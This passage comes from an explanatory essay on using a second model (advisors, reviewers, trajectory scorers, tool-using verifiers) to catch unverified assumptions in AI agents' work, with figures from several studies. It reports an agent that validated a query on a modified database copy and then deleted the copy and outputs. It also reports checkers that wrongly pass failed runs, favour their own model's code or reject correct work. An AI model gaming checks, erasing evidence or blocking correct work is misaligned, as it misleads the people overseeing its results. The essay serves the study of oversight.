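| Static reviewer | The finished work, sometimes with the request | No | Comment on the work or rewrite it |
| Trajectory scorer | The task and the full records of several runs | No | Pick one of the runs |
| Verifier with tools | The task, the record, and the system as the executor left it | Yes | Give a verdict, or send the executor back to work |

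To compare them, suppose that the executor in the index example is wrong, and the live orders table has no index on `customer_id`.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic introduced its advisor tool in April 2026, mainly to save money. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model does the whole task and consults a more capable one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make alone. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation as it stood in December 2026, a consultation has five steps:

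1. The executor decides to call the advisor, just as it might decide to run a command. The call itself carries no question.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole trajectory so far. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written in the current turn. The advisor receives it as quoted material, along with separate instructions from Anthropic.
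3. The advisor reasons about the trajectory and writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (word fragments) long. It has no tools.
4. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and returns only the advice.
5. The executor continues the task with the advice in its prompt.

The advisor can return a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but its advice is only text and can't block an action. If the call fails, for example because the trajectory is too long for the advisor to read, the executor gets an error message and continues without advice. Some advisor models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return encrypted advice that the executor can read but the developer can't.

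Anthropic suggests instructions that tell the executor when to call the advisor. For coding tasks, the executor should first find and read the relevant files, then consult the advisor before it writes anything, commits to an interpretation, or starts "building on an assumption". It should also call the advisor when it is stuck, is considering a change of approach, or thinks it has finished.

The wording about assumptions has the same weakness as asking an agent to list them, because the executor has to recognize that it is making one. The instruction to call before writing is more useful because it depends on the executor's next action, not its confidence. Anthropic's stricter version for its small Haiku models requires the executor to consult the advisor before its first edit or other change to the system, even a one-line edit. Under that rule, the agent would have to consult the advisor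 before changing the query, whatever it had assumed about the index.

Suppose the executor consults the advisor. The trajectory contains the claim about the index but no listing of the table's indexes, so a careful advisor could reply, "Run `\d orders` before you change the query." The executor runs the command and finds no index. Anthropic doesn't describe the tool this way, but the design implies that the advisor can identify claims the trajectory doesn't support, while only the executor can check whether they are true.

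The advisor can also miss the problem. It may find the index as plausible as the executor does and use its few hundred tokens to comment on the wording of the query. If the executor calls the advisor only before it has written anything about indexes, the advisor has no claim to question, though it could still recommend listing the indexes as a first step.

An advisor without tools can also make unverified assumptions. It might reply that the table clearly has no index and that the executor should create one. Under Anthropic's suggested instructions, the executor should give the advice serious weight but depart from it if a recommended step fails in practice or first-hand evidence contradicts a specific claim. If `\d orders` lists the index, the executor should trust that output over the advice and not create a second one.

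A passing test by the executor is weaker evidence against the advice. Anthropic tells the executor that such a pass is "evidence your test doesn't check what the advice is checking", as was the case for the test database with the invented index. The rule may be too strong in general, since a well-designed test can show that advice is wrong, but it guards against an executor using its own assumption to reject a correct warning.

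If the executor has retrieved data that supports one option and the advisor recommends another, the executor shouldn't silently switch. Anthropic tells it to call again, state both positions and ask which constraint decides between them. Because the call carries no text, the executor has to put this question in its message just before calling. A second call makes sense when the models interpret the same evidence differently, for example when two log messages suggest different causes. It can't establish whether the index exists, because discussing the table gives neither model new information about it.

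In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the executor likewise decides when to call the advisor. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, no setting forces a call, but a user can ask for one in the prompt.

### A reviewer that reads only the finished work

A static reviewer doesn't depend on the executor to request help, but it usually has much less information about the run. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a version that needs no special software. The user copies the finished code or document into a new conversation and asks a model to check its facts, internal consistency, fit with the intended environment, clarity for readers, and completeness. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a later experiment in which some reviewers also received the original request.

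In the index example, the reviewer gets the rewritten query but not the trajectory, so it doesn't see the executor's claim about the index unless the executor repeated it in a comment. A good reviewer could still write that the query will be fast only if `customer_id` has an index, which tells the developer what to check. But the reviewer can't tell whether the executor already checked this, so it would have to write the same comment either way. A developer who receives a dozen such conditions, most of them satisfied, may stop reading them.

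Song's results suggest that faults of this kind are hard to find by reading. The study used 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors of different types. Depending on the model and what it was given, reviewers found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 9% to 31% of the context errors, such as something that would not work in its intended setting. An automatic rule matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand, so the gap between the two types is more informative than the exact rates.

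Letting the reviewer rewrite the work doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer can make unverified assumptions too. For example, it might add a command that creates an index on `customer_id` without knowing whether one already exists or whether the developer would accept slower order entry in exchange for faster queries.

### A verifier that scores whole trajectories

A model that reads complete trajectories can see which checks the executor ran. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a model to choose among several attempts at the same task. They show it the task, a criterion and two trajectories, and ask it to score each trajectory from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct).

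An ordinary model judge reports only its most likely score. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it also has a probability for each score it didn't choose. Kwok and colleagues use all of them to calculate an expected score. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, and the model gives these probabilities:

| | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Ordinary judge | Expected score |
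|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40% | 60% | 5 | 4.6 |
| Run B | 20% | 80% | 5 | 4.8 |

The ordinary judge reports a tie, while the expected scores favour run B. Kwok and colleagues repeat the scoring *K* times for each of *C* criteria and take the average:

*R* = (1 / *CK*) · Σ *p*(*v*) · *v*

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the model assigns to score *v*, and the sum covers every possible score, criterion and repetition. The main setting uses eight repetitions and three criteria for coding tasks: whether the run meets all the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs and tool results show no signs of failure.

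They then rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and convert each pair into a preference:

*P*(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*R*_A − *R*_B))

The example scores become 0.90 and 0.95, so run B gets 0.512 of a win and run A gets 0.488. The system submits the run with the highest average over its comparisons. Comparing every pair among 20 runs would take 190 comparisons. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the runs in a ring and compare neighbours. Each run appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any bias the model has toward one position. They then compare the remaining runs only with the leaders. With three leaders, this takes at most 74 comparisons in total.

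The method needs access to a model's token probabilities, which aren't available for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Kwok and colleagues therefore also tested a workaround in which GPT-5.5 writes an analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads it and supplies the scores.

One of their cases closely resembles the index example. Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent let the original query finish on the real database, which took 5 minutes and 3 seconds, and confirmed that the new query returned the same rows. In the failed run, the agent gave up on the original query twice, the second time after 5 minutes and 2 seconds. It then copied the database, added three indexes to the copy, and ran the original query there to get a result for comparison.

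That comparison was unsound because the query returned only the first 500 rows, and the copy with indexes could order tied rows differently from the real database. The comparison passed, the agent deleted the copy and the saved outputs, and its query failed the hidden test.

In its written reasoning, the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably pointed out the flaw but often treated it as minor. When it scored the two runs 100 times as an ordinary judge on a 5-point scale, it gave them the same score 88 times. With expected scores on the 20-point scale, it ranked the successful run higher 77 times and the failed run higher 23 times. Kwok and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate their method, but it shows that a score alone can leave out much of what a verifier notices.

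In the index example, suppose five agents attempt the job and only one lists the table's indexes. The scorer can prefer that run because the agent checked. But all five could easily assume the index exists if the same model makes every attempt, since repeated attempts tend to fail together, as Cuadron and Gupta found in their software projects. The scorer would then still pick a winner, even though no agent had checked. An executor that receives only the score also can't use it to correct the mistake, because the score doesn't include an instruction to run `\d orders`.

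### A verifier that looks for itself

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, object that a scorer can judge only what the executor happened to record. Their system keeps two kinds of evidence apart. "Record" evidence comes from the tool calls in the trajectory, and "world" evidence comes from inspecting the system after the run. Several models with separate roles share the work:

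1. One model reads the task, the record and the final answer, and lists the executor's claims along with the claims they depend on. In the index example, the list should include the claim that `customer_id` has an index.
2. Another model works out what the finished job must achieve. It reads the task and some information about the starting state, but never the executor's account, so the executor can't shrink the goal to something like passing its own tests.
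3. A critic looks for missing checks, and for checks so strict that a correct solution would fail them.
4. Other models propose a way to carry out each check, run it, and review the result.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

If a check crashes or can't run, the program counts it as no evidence. It also doesn't mark the final result as verified from the record alone, even if every recorded command looks right.

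For the slow job, this verifier could list the indexes on `orders`, find none on `customer_id` and refute the claim. It would check the job separately by running and timing it. If the rewritten query were faster even without the index, the verifier would refute the executor's reasoning but still pass its work.

Suppose instead that the table does have the index. The verifier would confirm the claim, even though the executor was right only by luck. An advisor reading the trajectory could still object that nobody had checked. The verifier tests whether a claim is true, so it is better placed to prevent a bad result. The advisor can only test whether the claim has support, but this makes it better placed to spot a careless habit.

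A verifier with tools can also search for failures that don't appear in any trajectory. In one task, an agent wrote fast code for a calculation on small matrices, and the code passed the benchmark's tests. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the code gave a wrong answer. That input contained both very large and very small numbers, and the verifier saved it so that anyone could repeat the check.

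Tools don't help a verifier that inspects the wrong system. Sun and colleagues traced six tasks on which their verifier chose badly. In two, it approved a failed run because it had measured the result against files or settings that the agent had left behind. Similarly, if the verifier gets a captured copy of the executor's test database, it will find the index that the setup script created and confirm the false claim. In two other tasks, the verifier rejected the only correct run because it read a requirement too literally, and in the last two it couldn't run the decisive check.

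The verifier can also work while the executor is still on the task. The executor submits claims and receives any refutation with its next call. On two of the three benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried this, an executor that tried to finish without a satisfactory verdict was sent back to work, up to three times for each final claim. This comes closer to blocking than anything the advisor can do, but it made runs take roughly ten times as long.

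A verifier that can act on the system could erase the evidence of the executor's mistake, for example by creating the missing index itself. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical programs, one model lists the unresolved conditions and a second inspects the live environment, with instructions not to complete or repair the task. The verdict can be success, failure or uncertain. A separate 2026 paper with the same title, *VeriCUA*, also lets its verifier abstain when it has too little evidence.

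Abstaining matters because a verifier can also make unverified assumptions. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write verifiers for agent tasks and instructs it to include only checks that the available evidence can decide. If comparing the system before and after the run can show whether a requirement was met, nothing the agent said or did may override that result. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) adds an audit in which a model checks whether an earlier verdict relied on unsupported assumptions or lacked necessary evidence.

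### Fresh or shared context

A second model that reads the trajectory can notice that the executor never ran `\d orders` to check for the index. But it also reads the executor's claim that the index exists, its theory that the query is at fault, and its plan to rewrite the query, so it may suggest a better query instead of checking whether the query is the problem. A model with a fresh context isn't influenced by that theory, but it can't see which checks the executor skipped.

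Anthropic offers both designs. The advisor reads everything. The grader, described in *Define outcomes*, compares finished work with a written list of criteria in a separate context, to keep the executor's choices from influencing it. The grader returns its findings to the executor, which then revises the work.

In an example from Anthropic, an agent writes a brief with quotations from web pages. A grader then opens every cited page, searches for the quoted words and checks that they support the claim. The grader loses little by not seeing the record of the agent's work, because it can collect the evidence again. A reviewer with a fresh context and no tools loses much more, because it can neither read what the agent found nor search for the evidence itself.

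The evidence that a fresh context helps on its own is weak. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one. The average F1 score was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song had claimed a clear advantage for the new conversation in the first version of *Cross-Context Review*, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run in the original conversation might not be raw model output.

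A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh one. But the reviewers in new conversations also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changes two things. In one of the three rounds, most of the fresh reviews were in English, while the rule for matching them to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. That mismatch could have hidden some of the benefit of a fresh context.

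The context also made little difference to which errors Claude found. Song reports that, on average, a fresh review and one in the original conversation shared about 60% of the errors that either found, while two fresh reviews shared about 52%. If the original conversation gave the model particular blind spots, we would expect a fresh review to overlap less with a review in that conversation than with another fresh review.

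Anthropic's advisor falls between the two designs because it gets the executor's whole trajectory, but as quoted material from another agent. Song cites research in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. If that holds for current models, quoting the trajectory could help even when the advisor and executor are the same model. Song didn't test this, and the research excluded models that reason before they answer.

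A checker can also repeat its earlier conclusions without re-examining them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed many comments from reviewers of a scientific paper in a single conversation. After concluding that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, the model repeated nearly the same reasoning for all of that reviewer's later comments. Using one conversation meant that the model didn't have to reread the paper for each comment, but it stopped re-examining its first judgement. An advisor that the executor consults twice may have the same problem, because the trajectory it reads the second time includes its own first advice.

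Sun and colleagues avoid this choice by giving each model a different part of the information. In the index example, one model would identify what the job must achieve without reading the executor's theory, another would find the claim about the index in the record, and a third would query the table. A developer could more simply send an advisor the tool calls and results without the executor's conclusions. These would show that nobody had listed the indexes, but the advisor would have to infer from the query alone that the executor was relying on one.

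## Does a second model reduce the errors?

A second model can improve an agent's work or make it worse. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent repaired software using tests that another agent had written. When the same small model did both jobs, the tests lowered the success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%. Tests from a much stronger model raised it to 65.3%. The outcome depends on how good the first model already is, how many of its mistakes the second model catches, and how often the second model objects to correct work.

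### Detection and improvement

A second model can find a false premise without improving the work. For example, a reviewer might correctly point out that the orders table has no index on `customer_id`, but the executor might ignore the comment. A second model can also improve the work without finding the false premise. An advisor might suggest running the nightly job in smaller batches, which makes it faster even though neither model checks whether the index exists.

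Most of the available studies measured only whether the work improved, as Anthropic did for its advisor tool. Tao and colleagues also measured whether the tests were valid. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) counted how many questions an agent answered correctly with and without checks.

Cuadron and Gupta measured detection by asking models to accept or reject finished code, but code can be wrong for many reasons besides a false premise. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, came closest to testing for unverified assumptions. They counted how often a formal check exposed an agent's wrong answers about code, and traced some of those answers to assumptions about code the agent had not read. None of these researchers compared how many unverified assumptions an executor made with and without a second model, so the evidence that second models reduce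 them is mostly indirect.

### Fixes and regressions

Let *a* be the share of tasks that the executor gets right alone. Let *f* be the share of its failures that the second model's intervention turns into successes, and *r* the share of its successes that the intervention turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*

The second pass helps only if this is above zero, which means that

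*f*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose a reviewer leads the executor to fix 30% of its failures and break 5% of its successes. The same reviewer helps a weak executor and harms a strong one:

| Executor's success rate alone | *f*/*r* must exceed | Change with *f* = 30% and *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +12.5 points |
| 80% | 4 | +2 points |
| 90% | 9 | −1.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | −3.25 points |

When the executor is strong, the second model has few failures to fix and many successes it could break. A gain measured with a weak executor may therefore disappear or reverse with a better one, even if the second model is equally capable.

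### What the executor does with a false alarm

Suppose an executor makes 200 claims about a system, and 30 of them are false. A checker catches 70% of the false claims but also flags 20% of the true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| True claims | 34 | 136 | 170 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

The checker raises 21 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so only 38% of the claims it flags are false. The alarms are still informative, because the false rate is 15% among all the claims and 6% among those it doesn't flag.

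If the executor checks only the claims that raise an alarm, it runs 55 commands instead of 200, corrects the 21 false claims and keeps the 34 true ones, which leaves it with 191 true claims. If it instead treats each alarm as proof and reverses the claim without checking, it corrects the same 21 but makes the 34 true claims false. That leaves 157 true claims, fewer than the 170 it started with. Here *f* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.2, a ratio of 3.5. Because 85% of the executor's original claims were true, the ratio would have to exceed 5.7 for reversal to increase the number of true claims.

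This also shows how detection relates to the quality of the final work. For the second model to fix a failure, it has to flag it (with probability *h*) and the executor has to repair it (with probability *s*). For it to cause a regression, it has to flag a success (*q*) and the executor has to break it (*b*). The change in the success rate is therefore

(1 − *a*)*hs* − *aqb*

Researchers who study detection measure *h* and *q*, while those who study task success measure only the combined result. If the executor checks every alarm against the system, *b* stays close to zero, so even a checker that raises many false alarms can be useful.

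### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models could tell wrong code from correct code in their chains of software requests. For each of ten models, they paired each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 items without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls per item, before accepting, rejecting or abstaining.

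These are the results for six of the ten:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. The strict reviewers caught more mistakes mainly because they rejected more code overall, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code and 58% of the correct code, so its verdict was almost no help in telling them apart.

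Youden's *J* measures this separation as the share of wrong code that a reviewer rejects plus the share of correct code that it accepts, minus 1. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that ignores the code scores 0. Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.15.

Running code didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' tests ran the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but usually gave the same result for the correct and wrong versions. The wrong version failed the tests and the correct one passed in only 2% to 13% of the pairs that could be compared, depending on the reviewer.

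The strict reviewers were also much more lenient with code written by the same model. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own model's wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They weren't told which model had written the code, so a likely explanation is that a model tends to accept a misreading of a request that it would make itself.

The test was hard because every wrong implementation was one that its author had already submitted as finished. Some of the hidden tests were flawed, so some verdicts may be unfair to the reviewers.

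Half the code in this test was wrong, while agents in the main experiment introduced a new failure on about 9% of requests. If the reviewers' rates stayed the same, 1,000 submissions with 90 wrong ones would produce these alarms:

| Reviewer | Wrong submissions flagged | Correct submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 531 |

False alarms may damage the code less than these numbers suggest. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some of their correct submissions had failed. The work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. If *b* is 2% and executors repair 35% of their flagged mistakes (within the range achieved with a bare failure message), the formula gives a gain of about 0.6 points per request with Opus 5.5 as reviewer and 0.8 points with Astra. Astra's larger gain would require an extra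 repair round on 59% of submissions, compared with 9% for Opus 5.5.

This estimate combines separate experiments, and nobody ran the two reviewers in this way. It also assumes that the mistakes a reviewer notices are as easy to repair as the ones it misses. Even so, the gain is small because Opus 5.5 misses most mistakes and Astra produces many false alarms.

A better reviewer could reduce errors further, but only to a limited extent. When the hidden tests served as a reviewer that was never wrong, and executors got one attempt at a repair after each failed request, the share of chains that agents completed rose from 51% to 59%. Many mistakes remained because the executors couldn't repair them even when they knew something was wrong.

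### A separate agent for the tests

A reviewer's tests may be more useful if the executor receives their output instead of a verdict. Tao and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes a test and another repairs the code:

1. The test agent reads a bug report and the faulty code, but never sees the repair agent's work. It writes a test for the behaviour that the report describes.
2. An ordinary program runs the test on the faulty code. The test must fail there, since a test that passes can't detect the bug. The test agent has up to five attempts.
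3. The repair agent writes its first repair from the bug report, without seeing the test's result.
4. The program runs the test on the repaired code. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise its work up to five times, but it can't change the test.
5. If the test passes, the program submits the repair. The repair agent can also submit a repair that fails the test if it thinks the test is wrong.

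In one case from Django, a library for building websites, a function had to raise an error if its argument had the wrong type. The repair agent's first version checked the type only when the argument counted as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so the function skipped the check. The test agent had written a test for an empty list, which failed. The repair agent then changed the condition so that only a missing argument would skip the check.

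This separation only prevents the repair agent from sharing its theory with the test agent or weakening the test to suit its code. If both agents misread the bug report in the same way, a wrong repair can still pass the test.

Tao and colleagues therefore measured how many bugs got a valid test, meaning one that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' own repair. They didn't use this information to select tests for the repair agent. Both agents used Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, before and after special training for their roles. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs:

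| Source of the tests | Bugs with a valid test | Success, untrained repair agent | Success, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained repair agent scored 3.9 points lower with the untrained test agent. Even if the tests led to no fixes, the repair agent must have broken at least 6.4% of its correct repairs. If it fixed 10% of its incorrect repairs, it must have broken almost 13% of its correct ones. When a test failed on correct code, the repair agent often didn't recognize the false alarm.

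Tao and colleagues emphasize the rise in repair success from 61.2% to 72.6% when they trained both agents. But training the repair agent raised its success to 68.3% without any tests, so the tests account for 4.3 of the 11.4 points. Those 4.3 points include the benefit of extra computation, because the system writes a test and can make several more repair attempts. The researchers did not compare the two-agent system with a single agent that had the same total budget. Retrying can help on its own, as Verma found with small coding models.

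The method also worked when the same strong model wrote the tests and repaired the bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 81.5% of the bugs without separate tests and 85.7% with tests it had written in a separate conversation. Starting from 81.5%, tests increase the total number of repairs only if the share of failures they fix is more than 4.4 times the share of successes they break. The gain implies that the tests helped fix at least 23% of the bugs the model had failed to repair without them.

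On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.7 points from its own tests, although the benchmark's hidden tests raised its success by 11.8 points. The test agent can test only the requirements it notices. A bug in SWE-bench Pro typically has three hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, so Tao and colleagues suggest that a test of a single behaviour missed more of what the repair had to do.

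### Anthropic's figures for its advisor

Anthropic reports better task success in its announcement of the advisor tool. The company sells both the executor and the advisor models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work well together. Claude Opus 4.6 was the advisor in every test.

The largest gain was on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% of them correctly alone and 41.2% with the advisor, a difference of about 272 questions. It had one attempt at each question, with extended reasoning turned off in both conditions.

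An executor this weak has much to gain. At a success rate of 19.7%, a second model helps as long as *f* is more than a quarter of *r*. Even so, the advisor must have helped fix at least 27% of Haiku's failures. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did better on its own. Anthropic says Haiku's score with the advisor was 29% lower than Sonnet's, which puts Sonnet at about 58%, but Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less per task.

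The advisor raised a stronger executor's score much less. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with the advisor, or about eight more problems solved per trial, averaged over five trials. The advisor also reduced the cost per task by 11.9%.

The two conditions on SWE-bench Multilingual also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone could use extended reasoning, while Sonnet with the advisor had it turned off and received Anthropic's suggested instructions for coding. Those instructions might prevent some unverified assumptions even without an advisor, and turning off extended reasoning could have lowered both the score and the cost. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in score and cost came from the advice.

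Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for fixes and regressions, or whether the advisor questioned any unsupported claims. On BrowseComp, Opus could have helped by suggesting better searches or recognizing the answer. A researcher would have to count the unsupported claims in Haiku's trajectories with and without the advisor to find out whether Opus reduced unverified assumptions.

### Formal checks on an agent's reasoning

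Sistla and colleagues used a program, rather than a second model, to check an agent's reasoning. They asked an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The agent could search the code base and read its files.

In one example, the first piece of code called `session_input.has_value()` and the second called `IsEmpty(session_input)`. The agent inferred from "common C++ programming patterns" that the two functions were logical opposites, and wrongly concluded that the pieces of code were equivalent. As in the index example, the agent relied on how such functions usually work when it could have looked up how these two worked.

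To check the answer, a model translated both pieces of code into simple logical facts, such as which value reaches which variable and which condition controls which line. A logic program called Soufflé then tested whether every relevant variable would end up with an equivalent value. Soufflé treats differently named functions as different unless the facts show otherwise, so it did not recognize `has_value` and `IsEmpty` as opposites.

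The check exposed another assumption in code that reserves memory. One version stored the size of the memory area before checking whether the reservation had succeeded, and the other stored it afterwards, so the two versions left different values if the reservation failed. The agent assumed that the calling code would handle this, although it hadn't seen that code.

Across 20 questions, the results were:

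| | Check confirmed the answer | Check rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was right | 9 | 3 |
| Agent was wrong | 2 | 6 |

The check caught six of the agent's eight mistakes but also rejected three of its twelve correct answers. Reversing every rejected answer would have raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 15. The fix rate would have been 75% and the regression rate 25%, a ratio of 3, which is above the 1.5 needed to improve accuracy. But Sistla and colleagues picked the questions by hand, including 15 that they knew their method could handle, so the rates may be much worse on ordinary code.

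The check rejects unsupported assumptions without finding out whether they are true. If `has_value` and `IsEmpty` had been opposites, it would have rejected a correct answer. It did reject a correct answer in another case, where a programmer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements. The rejection is still useful to an executor that can look up the functions, because it identifies the claim that needs checking.

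Looking up the functions may not be enough. When Sistla and colleagues gave the agent the definitions of `has_value` and `IsEmpty`, it still reached the wrong conclusion. The check also depends on a model's translation of the code, and the researchers left verifying that translation to future work. In both mistakes the check missed, the agent hadn't found all the relevant code and wrongly concluded that the two pieces of code differed. The check confirmed this because it used the same incomplete information.

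### A pilot with simple rules

Afoud and Wu also used ordinary program logic to check an agent, but with much simpler rules. Their pilot had 47 runs on five questions. To answer each question, the agent had to connect four facts from 20 short paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

The checks were rules that rejected an answer if, for example, it was empty or had the wrong type, such as a place when the question asked for a person. The agent got none of ten attempts right without the checks. With them, it got eight right and declined to answer the other two.

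These ten attempts were two rounds of the same five questions. With the checks, the second round reproduced the first exactly, so the result is effectively four out of five. Without the checks, the agent never gave an answer in ten attempts. It ran out of steps or, when the researchers removed the step limit, repeated the same action until the company hosting the model stopped it. The version with checks also blocked identical repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain the difference.

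In another version, the same 8B model also judged the agent's plans and results. Across all versions, simple rules produced eight of the nine recorded corrections, and the judge produced one. The judge also rejected all five plans it reviewed, partly for not guaranteeing what a search would return, which no plan could do.

One failed run shows how a false premise can pass every rule. The question involved a navigator who had explored the coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that Esparza came from Guadalajara in Mexico. Following its plan, it then looked for a navigator connected with that region and settled on the wrong person. Next, it looked for an explorer of "the region" named in the previous result, although that result was a person. The rules accepted each result because it was a non-empty answer of the expected type and appeared in one of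 the paragraphs. A check that compared each result with what the next step needed could have found the mismatch.

The pilot can't show whether the checks reduce confident mistakes, because the model never gave a wrong final answer. In informal runs with larger models, Afoud and Wu saw fluent wrong answers. A model acting as judge rejected some that had passed every rule, for example because the evidence was about someone else. They didn't include those runs in their counts.

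### Does a checker beat simple trust?

Accepting all of the executor's answers takes no extra computation and gives the executor's accuracy. A checker that overturns some of them does better only if *f*/*r* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), the same condition as before. A checker's accuracy should therefore be compared with the executor's, not with chance.

The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every submission. If 90 of every 1,000 submissions were wrong, accepting everything would be right 91% of the time, while Opus 5.5 would be right about 86% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 43%. A developer might still prefer Opus 5.5 to no reviewer, because a missed mistake can do more harm than a false alarm. Opus 5.5 would catch 21 of the 90 mistakes and raise 71 false alarms, so its review is worthwhile if catching one mistake prevents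 more harm than about 3.4 false alarms cause, leaving aside the cost of the review itself.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, directly compared checking a model's answers with simply trusting them, although the checkers were people rather than a second model. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first said which answer they thought more likely, then saw GPT-4's answer and were told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

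GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants were right on 74%. A second group, which also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to research, was right on 73%, not a significant difference. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours researching, and on average they would have done just as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. They may have corrected some of its mistakes, but they must have overturned at least as many of its correct answers.

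The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They cite studies that found similar biases in language models, but they didn't test whether a model checking another model behaves the same way. If it does, an advisor that reads the executor's theory before looking for problems would be especially prone to this bias.

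Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On its factual questions, participants did best when they didn't discuss the question with the model. This suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. A pair can do well this way without either member finding a mistake in the other's reasoning. A strong advisor could likewise raise a weak executor's score by supplying correct answers the executor lacks, and the executor might still make as many unverified assumptions as before.

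Several participants said they trusted GPT-4's wrong answer because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if their research would probably have uncovered one. Experts reviewed the research suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

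## Which model should work and which should check, and when?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on programming problems, with each model reviewing the other's code. When Claude reviewed code by GPT-5.5, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed code by Claude, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. Claude was the more useful reviewer, but its own unreviewed code was correct slightly more often than the GPT-5.5 code it had reviewed.

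### Both orders on the same problems

The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. Xiang and colleagues chose medium and hard problems that appeared after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized the solutions. Their results cover the 116 problems for which all six conditions produced a usable program.

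The six conditions were each model working alone, each model reviewing its own program, and each model reviewing the other's. The executor, which studies of code review call the writer, read the problem and returned a Python program. The reviewer read the problem and the program, looked for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, and returned a final program, which could be the original. It could not run code. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

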